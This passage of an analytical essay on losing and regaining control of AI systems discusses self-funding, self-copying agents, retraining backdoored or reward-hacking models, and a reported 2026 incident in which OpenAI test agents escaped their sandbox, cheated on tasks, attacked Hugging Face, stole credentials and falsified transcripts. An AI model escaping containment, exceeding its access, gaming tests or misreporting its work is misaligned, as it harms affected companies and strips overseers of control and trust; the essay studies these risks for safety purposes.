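Conway Research gives creators full rights to audit their agents, and lists commands for checking an agent's status, reading its logs and adding money. A creator can see what her agent is doing, but none of these commands lets her redirect it. She can still close the program if it runs on her own computer, or stop adding money and wait for its funds to run out.

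### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to escape all four powers. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself running, and that plans and acts without needing people to take part. They expect agents to approach this in stages:

- *Level 1.* A person supplies the accounts, the computer and the money, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them.
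- *Level 2.* The agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host.
- *Level 3.* The agent starts copies of itself elsewhere, so it survives the loss of any one computer.
- *Level 4.* The agent also revises its strategies and code when platforms find ways to block it.

Two of these steps have a numerical condition. If *R* is the agent's revenue over some period and *C* is everything it spends on models, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts, it reaches Level 2 when

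expected *R* ≥ *C*

It reaches Level 3 when it starts new copies faster than others can take them down:

λ(started) > λ(taken down)

In the version Qu and colleagues analyse, even a Level 4 agent keeps the goal its developer gave it. The developer chooses the goal once and cannot change it afterwards. Wiener said that people in this situation had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine.

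Qu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such agents are possible in the near term, because wallets, rented computing and self-updating software already exist and somebody only has to combine them. They acknowledged that no full example existed yet. Small errors build up over long jobs, and an agent that modifies itself can break what used to work. They cited a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved so much since that the result is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

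On this scale, Spore.fun's first agent reached Level 2 while people were buying its coin. Producing offspring didn't raise it to Level 3, because the developers could have shut down the agent and all its offspring with the same kill switch.

### What a wallet doesn't buy

Wallets for agents are now easy to get. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes products that build an agent into a wallet, so that users need no engineering skill. Some sellers claim that this makes an agent autonomous. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list this claim among misconceptions and half-truths in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

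AI researchers call a system "autonomous" if it acts on what it perceives and learns, instead of following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for a program that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down. Many agents are autonomous in the first sense, but giving them a crypto wallet doesn't make them autonomous in the second, because the people who run the models and servers can still switch them off. The wallet only lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, which ordinary financial software can do too.

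This is a strong objection to the way Conway Research advertises Automaton. It is a weaker one to Qu and colleagues, who agree that an agent with plenty of money and a single host is easy to stop. Allen and colleagues in turn name unstoppable agents as a danger that could arise from combining AI with decentralised networks. What remains in dispute is how many suppliers an agent needs and whether it could replace all of them. At present it needs at least these:

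- *A language model.* Most agents rent one from a company that can close their account.
- *Computers.* Automaton's agents run on Conway Research's own cloud service or on a creator's machine. Sealed hardware prevents the owner from reading an agent's keys, but the owner can still unplug it.
- *Platforms.* X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a phone number from users of its developer tools, and has banned inauthentic accounts since April 2025.
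- *People with money.* An agent needs customers, speculators or a sponsor, and it needs suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

Access to a company's models can end quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both for all customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had invoked export controls. A Blockchain Commons author who promotes "self-sovereign computing" took the event as proof that an off switch exists and that a government controls it.

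The order had nothing to do with self-supporting agents, but it would have halted any agent that relied only on those two models. An agent that could switch to another company's model, as Automaton's agents can, would have kept running.

Copies that share a supplier also protect an agent less than the condition for Level 3 suggests. Suppose an agent has ten copies, and each week it starts three more and loses two. After 12 weeks it has 22. If all 22 rent the same company's model, that company can stop them in an afternoon once it has found them among its other customers.

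An agent doesn't need a model company's permission to operate if it runs a model whose weights are public, although it still needs computers and money. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

### Money earned and money given

The few published accounts suggest that earning money is difficult. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, the programmer vmxd describes a 14-day run of unnamed software whose sales pitch matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, many of them unsolicited sales proposals. It spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing.

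Another AI agent, samiopenlife, published its accounts in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Its income covered about 2% of its costs. In a later post, *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, samiopenlife accepts a reviewer's objection that its budget comes from outside. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped on a similar earn-or-die platform. Users had paid the deposits that funded these agents, and the site marks some of the agents "user killed".

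These are small, self-reported cases, and anyone with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it. Sigil Wen, who created Automaton, is vague about which strategies make money, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). But he was then paying for much of the experiment himself. He loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his credit cards. While an agent earns nothing, whoever pays its bills can stop it by not adding more money, which makes that person an operator of sorts.

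An agent doesn't have to earn money, however, if somebody gives it enough at the start. Hu and Rong mention Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with its own social-media account, which received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. The agent samiopenlife costs about $30 a day. At that rate, the $114,000 in the wallet of Spore.fun's first agent would last more than ten years if it kept its value. The condition for Level 2 describes an agent that can pay its way indefinitely, but a lump sum of that size is enough to stop anyone from cutting off its funds for a decade.

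### Why people build them

Wen argues that AI models could already do far more than people let them. An agent that needs a server or a web address still has to wait for a person to sign in or authorise the payment. He also argues that developing such agents in public, where people can watch them, is safer than developing them in secret.

Open development helps outsiders study the software, but they learn less from it about any particular agent, which may have rewritten its code since it started. Open development also lets anyone copy the software and delete the three laws before running it, because the ban on editing them applies only to the agent.

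Other supporters make more modest claims. Nancy quotes the developer Nader Dabit, who wants more experiments of this kind even if they fail. Nancy also reports that the media company Bankless thinks self-funding agents are worth testing in a controlled environment, because agents are expensive to run. These supporters need not wish anyone harm or want AI to replace humanity, which are among the motives listed in the safety reports.

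Profit is also a motive, and it affects which controls remain. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that depends less on any one platform is less likely to lose its income when that platform bans it. Developers therefore have a financial reason to put their agents beyond the reach of platforms, but not to give up the money. An agent's copies could each keep their earnings, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a tax, and Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can still halt the copies by withdrawing the funds.

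### What the critics object to

Automaton's best-known critic is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that on 19 February he told Wen that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world. He wrote that this greater distance produces useless output today, but would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome with more powerful AI. Wiener also worried about correction that comes too late.

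Buterin also rejected the claim that Automaton is sovereign, because it relies on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Those companies can stop an agent that depends on them, so this objection seems to conflict with his first unless the first is mainly about the future. Automaton is fairly safe now partly because it is less independent than advertised, and its builders are working to make it as independent as they claim.

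COAI Research is more concerned with responsibility. A creator may audit her agent but has no duty to step in, and once it has children and grandchildren, no single person can keep track of them. Matthias thought that responsibility disappears when people lack control. Here the creator gave up control deliberately, so the reply about the epileptic driver applies to her, because she knew the risk and chose to start the agent.

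### Who gave up control, and who only said so

In Spore.fun, Tong's team gave up some control. It let the agents post and trade without approval, and it stored their keys where no person could read them. But the team could shut down any agent, and it changed the rules when the agents were in trouble, so people never lost the power to stop or correct the experiment, despite the advertised rule that humans could only watch. The people who bought the coins had much less control than the developers. They could influence the agents only indirectly, through social media, trading and votes on the design of offspring, and shutting down an agent couldn't get their money back.

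With Automaton, the creator no longer approves each step the agent takes. "No human operator required" is accurate in that sense, but it could mislead readers into thinking that nobody can stop the agent. The creator can stop it as long as she runs its computer or pays its bills. If it earns enough to move to machines it rents itself, she may lose that power, but the companies that supply the machines and the models keep it. Those companies may not know which agent to stop, or have any reason to look for it.

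By contrast, someone who launched a full self-sovereign agent with a public model, its own money and copies on several hosts would knowingly remove every means of control that a single person or company could use. The hosts might still be able to contain it by acting together.

The retiring founder could already get part of what he wants. If the firm pays the purchasing agent's hosting bill, his successors can stop the agent by not paying. If he instead leaves $110,000 in a wallet that only the agent can use, it can pay $30 a day for ten years, and his successors would have to persuade the hosting company to switch it off. They could still tell the firm's bank to refuse the agent's orders, in which case it might run for the full ten years without buying anything for the firm.

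## Whether lost control can be regained

Regaining control of a system is different from undoing what it did. A manager who switches off her purchasing agent may still have a yard full of door seals that it ordered. Conversely, if a supplier rejects a huge order as an obvious mistake, the firm avoids the harm, but the agent is still out of control and goes on ordering.

### How much time people have

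The timing condition drawn from Wiener applies here with a later deadline, the moment when the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(irreversible)

The time taken to regain control is counted from the system's first error. Suppose the agent sends a bad order at 9 p.m. and the staff see it ten hours later, when they arrive for work. The manager needs two hours to work out whether it is a mistake or a clever purchase, and cancelling it by phone takes another hour. The order is then cancelled 13 hours after it was sent, which leaves 11 hours to spare if the supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours.

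If the supplier accepts cancellations for only six hours, the firm is seven hours too late. A quicker manager couldn't have cancelled the order in time, because the deadline passed four hours before anyone saw it. If deciding and cancelling still took as long, the staff would have to notice the order within three hours, which means paying for a night shift or an automatic alert.

The firm can cancel only some of a stream of bad orders. If the agent places 4,000 orders a day and all of them are bad after 9 p.m., the firm can still cancel those from the last six hours. It cannot cancel those from the first seven hours, about 1,170 orders.

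Learning can shorten the cancellation deadline without anyone noticing. Suppliers who allow only six hours for cancellation take less risk and may charge less, so an agent scored on price may gradually come to favour them. The firm can then no longer cancel bad orders placed overnight, even though its stop button and staff rota haven't changed.

If the firm misses the deadline, it can still regain control of the agent, but some of the harm will remain. The main ways to regain control are to switch the agent off, restore an earlier version or retrain it.

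### Switching off

Switching off a learning system works if there is only one copy of it and people can manage without it. An agent with copies on several hosts keeps running when one host stops it. A firm that no longer employs buyers can stop its purchasing agent at any time, but it can't manage without the agent for the two years it would take to hire and train new buyers. The firm needs another way to buy stock in the meantime, rather than a better off switch. It could, for example, place standing orders with its main suppliers.

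An agent can also leave things running after it stops. It may have scheduled payments, signed contracts that renew automatically, or written scripts that place orders without it. Whoever switches it off therefore needs a list of these arrangements, and the only list may be in the agent's own records.

### Restoring an earlier version

Rollback lets people keep using the system, as long as they can find a version from before the fault. Suppose a firm has saved its agent every night for 90 nights, and the agent now pays new suppliers without asking. If the fault has persisted since it first appeared, the manager can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Seven tests are enough because 2^7 is 128, which is more than 90. But the test has to reveal the fault. If the agent misbehaves only during a port strike, all 90 versions may pass a test that doesn't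 simulate one.

Restoring an earlier version of the agent also discards anything useful it has learned since. If its orders cost 0.3% more for each week it is out of date, as assumed earlier, a six-week rollback adds about $1,800 to weekly spending of $100,000, which most firms would accept.

The data are a harder problem. Suppose customers wanted 60 door seals a day in April, but the faulty agent stocked only 20, so the records show sales of 20 a day. If the firm restores the March version and trains it on April's records, it will underestimate demand and order too few again. In the symbols used at the start, rollback restores θ, but the results *r* are still distorted by the faulty orders.

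The firm could mark the days with empty shelves as unknown, but it can't find out how many door seals customers would have bought. It could delete all of April, but it would lose real information, such as a supplier's new prices. The manager also has to restore the agent's notes and tools along with its weights. Otherwise, a note that she dislikes questions will survive the rollback and affect the older version in the same way.

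### Training the fault away

If no clean version exists, developers can try to train the fault out. A 2024 experiment is the best-known reason to doubt that this works. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. When the researchers trained against examples of the bad behaviour, some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so the fault showed up less in tests but was still there.

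Somebody had planted that fault and tied it to a trigger, but later work on faults that arise as a side effect of training is more encouraging. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore such a model. They also found a pattern of activity inside the models that rose with the misbehaviour. Checking for such a pattern could reveal a fault even when testers don't know which question to ask.

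However, a model can recover in one setting but not in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely, even attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked.

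Together, these results suggest that retraining works on faults that the trainers can bring out. In *Sleeper Agents*, an ordinary tester would have had to guess the trigger, whereas a few general questions exposed the fault in Betley and colleagues' model.

If a few hundred examples can repair a model, a few hundred bad ones might undo the repair in a system that keeps learning during use. The purchasing agent processes that many orders in a couple of hours. Retraining it would help only briefly unless the firm also changed the feedback that caused the fault.

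### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early and simple case. The company released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and invited the public to talk to it, saying it would get smarter as they did. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, often by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Two days later Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft chose to let strangers influence the bot in public but didn't foresee what they would do. Its loss of control therefore resembles that of the vendor who switched on learning without thinking about the review.

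Tay was easy to stop because it ran on Microsoft's own servers, nobody depended on it, and thousands of people noticed its public mistakes within hours. Microsoft deleted the worst posts, but couldn't delete other people's screenshots.

A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay began posting the same message repeatedly, and Microsoft withdrew it again. The company had regained the power to stop Tay, but it never showed that it could control what Tay said while the public talked to it. Microsoft later released a different chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics.

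### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that led California to sue OpenAI raises the same questions about much more capable systems. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account on the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

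OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Besides switching off its usual safeguards for the test, it made several choices that turned out to matter:

- It gave agents that were supposed to be isolated a shared server from which to install software. The server could reach the internet, and many agents used the same login.
- It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Most of those that later took part in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.
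- It didn't run the monitors that read models' reasoning, although it used them on many training runs.
- It kept tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

Each of these had an ordinary reason, such as convenience or a wish to see what the models could do at their best, and none was a decision to let the agents out.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in the shared server, used it to leave each other messages, and reached the internet through it. About 1,200 agents joined the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and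 reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents had probably learned some of this during training. OpenAI describes tasks that a model could complete only by going beyond its intended tools, and models that did so earned a reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model, such probing became more frequent over time. Like the coin-collecting agent's reward, this one didn't distinguish between what the developers wanted and something else that scored equally well.

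### Five chances to notice

People had several warnings:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents in the test | The staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The shared server had failed, and agents had administrator's rights on it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
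| About 13 July | Hugging Face discovered an intruder | It locked the agents out |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |

The rebuilt server contained the agents for less than two days. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and took the first secrets from a Hugging Face server about 76 hours later. OpenAI's next alert came about 276 hours after the agents regained internet access, more than a week too late to prevent the first theft, mostly because the company didn't notice they had got out.

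Counting from June, the main problem was inaction rather than a failure to notice. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly traced it to the test. They had plenty of time to act but decided they didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

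The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its side. The technical report partly reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI itself. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that both companies were probably investigating the same agents.

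### How it ended, and what remained

The attack ended in stages, perhaps partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. To investigate, it had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran a model with public weights on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.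 Without such a model available, reaching a decision would have taken much longer.

On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, and gained full control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one behind the main attack, and got back in with keys they found on the server, where earlier agents had left them.

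OpenAI took longer still to find everything it had to switch off. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and it locked away their weights. On 29 July it found one more version still in use. OpenAI owned the machines and had the right to turn them off, and nothing suggests that the agents had hidden this version.

The companies could replace credentials and rebuild servers, but they couldn't make copied information secret again. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public collections. Part of the record is also unreliable, because agents had falsified the output of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found were all small experiments, but they can't rule out subtler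 ones, and they had to rely heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to read the transcripts.

OpenAI could have ended the tests on any day in June or July, and it did take the affected server offline on 5 July. But like Wiener's factory owner, it did not understand what it was looking at. The incident is good evidence that people may not stop capable agents in time even when they are able to. It does little to show that such agents can prevent people from stopping them.

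OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that after the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule would require responders to pause it if they were still unsure whether the alert was real.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company tuned the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. In other tests after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products, so at least part of the fault could be suppressed without retraining. OpenAI chose to stop all training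 and use of the research model.

### Containing a system before removing the threat

The events of 5 to 8 July are a small example of a mistake that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns against. Gruetzemacher divides the response to an incident into containment, which stops the system from doing more harm, and neutralisation, which removes the threat itself. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, they face the same threat again. OpenAI's rebuild wiped the message board and closed the known flaw, but the agents that returned to the server on 8 July ran on the same model, with the same behaviour learned in training, and they found another flaw and built another board.

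Gruetzemacher considers much larger events, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. When it is extremely costly but still possible, containment means cutting the system off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. The plan has three levels. At the lowest, a developer isolates a system within one facility. At the next, authorities shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. At the highest, they turn off power and other critical infrastructure, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

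The cause determines how people should move through these levels. When automated systems interact too fast, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. These act automatically and are easy to reset, and a breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. Against an AI system that works to undermine control, people should escalate in steps that each require higher authorisation, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

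Verifying that the system is gone may be the hardest part. A hostile system could have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices that would start up again when the networks return. One proposal is to send another AI system to hunt for them, but it might need to be as unconstrained as its target. The only sure method Gruetzemacher offers is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, and he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

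He suggests that people should use a level of containment when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. Since nobody will be certain how an incident would develop, it helps to add a probability. If a shutdown costs *C*, and without it there is a probability *p* of damage *D*, the shutdown is worth its cost when

*p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose shutting down a region's data centres would cost $10 billion and the incident might cause $200 billion of damage. The authorities should act once they think that damage is more than 5% likely. If hospitals and food suppliers had backups that cut the cost of a shutdown to $2 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. Preparing for the shutdown therefore makes it reasonable to act earlier, on weaker evidence. This is Gruetzemacher's main argument for investing in backups, and it holds up even for someone who thinks hostile AI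 is unlikely, because the same backups help in a storm or a cyberattack.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan doesn't cover how to detect and verify the incident. He thinks catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. But a disaster is easy to see only once it is under way, and for weeks the July incident looked like a minor misuse of a server.

### Could people ever regain control of a far more capable system?

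Some writers think that no plan of this kind would work against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists five things that meaningful control would require. People would have to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He gives three reasons why they couldn't:

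- Control is a contest, and people would be competing with something faster and better at strategy.
- Even a system with good aims would think too quickly and in too much depth for human supervision to mean much.
- Competition pushes developers to delegate more and to leave out safeguards.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy adds a logical argument that complete control, in which a system carries out every order, is impossible. If someone orders the system to disobey, it will have disobeyed whether or not it follows that order.

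Yampolskiy's argument that no system can follow the order "disobey" is valid, but it rules out very little, since it applies equally to a well-trained dog. Control in the sense used here requires people to reach goals that are plausibly attainable, and having a contradictory order obeyed isn't one. People may still be able to stop a system that can't follow such an order.

Aguirre's point about speed is much stronger because it follows from the timing condition. A system that works 50 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 27 days to work in the 13 hours that the warehouse needed. People can't make up that difference by deciding a little faster.

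Gruetzemacher, drawing on work at the research organisation RAND, argues that even a superintelligent system would need electricity and computers, so people don't have to outsmart it if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations could have manual shutdowns that no software can override. He thinks measures like these could make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

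This answers part of Aguirre's first argument. People who cannot control a system at full strength may still be able to weaken it. Without powered data centres, the system would lose its advantage in speed and would no longer be far more capable than they are.

But the reply depends on several conditions that may not last. Somebody has to know which power stations and data centres to shut down, and the people who operate them have to be willing to do it, even if the system is very persuasive. Society has to survive the shutdown. And the system must not already control enough robots, factories and power plants to supply itself. The reply gets weaker as people hand over more of these, so Aguirre's third argument, about competition, may be the most important.

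The claim that control could never be regained is therefore too strong in general, but it becomes true of a given system if people lose control of everything that system needs. Gruetzemacher agrees that recovery is impossible in some cases, and proposes that experts list the conditions that keep it possible. Such a list would show how much of Aguirre's conclusion depends on choices that people have yet to make.

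### Noticing in time

These measures help only if people realise they need them. In July, the agents wrote openly about cheating and breaking into another company's systems, even while they were looking for ways to falsify their transcripts. A monitor that reads reasoning could therefore have caught them early. If future agents write down less of their reasoning, the same monitor will detect less.

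Even open reasoning is hard to follow when there is so much of it. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI assistance in six days to study them. The AI assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that the investigators missed for some time.

A company's plan to respond within an hour of an alert depends on getting the alert. Anything that makes agents' work harder to follow lengthens the first of the three times, and often the second.

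### Is a deliberate loss easier to reverse?

Somebody who gave up control on purpose at least knows what is missing. How much this helps depends on what they left in place, as the four ways of losing the purchasing agent show:

| How the firm lost control | What people know about the cause | What they can use to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The manager removed her approval step | She knows exactly what she removed | The old step, while the buyers are still there |
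| The founder ordered an agent without an off switch | The vendor knows what it left out | Only outside help, such as the bank or the hosting company |
| The vendor didn't think about how the agent might learn | Nothing until somebody investigates | Usually the stop command and saved versions |
| Faulty chips corrupted the agent and its stop command | Nothing until engineers test the machine | The plug, and copies stored elsewhere |

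The manager can regain control most easily. She doesn't need to investigate what went wrong, and she can restore the step in an afternoon. Her advantage fades as people leave and the firm comes to depend on the agent. She also has to want to restore the step, and she still faces the competitor that ships a day sooner.

In the accidental cases, people know less at first but often have better tools for regaining control, because nobody deliberately removed those tools. Microsoft hadn't expected Tay's behaviour but could still withdraw the chatbot within a day. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but could then stop them. Control is harder to regain when an accident also destroys the stop command.

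Loss of control is hardest to reverse when somebody wanted it, because the designer will have looked for ways to regain control and blocked them. Developers who publish a model's weights face a similar difficulty even if they don't want to lose control, because they can't recall the copies. Regaining control may also mean dealing with a person who opposes it. For example, if the founder is still alive when his successors stop the agent, he could pay for another one.

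Unlike OpenAI's staff in July, his successors would learn from the vendor's plans on the first day that the agent has no stop command. They could then go straight to the hosting company instead of looking for a stop command.
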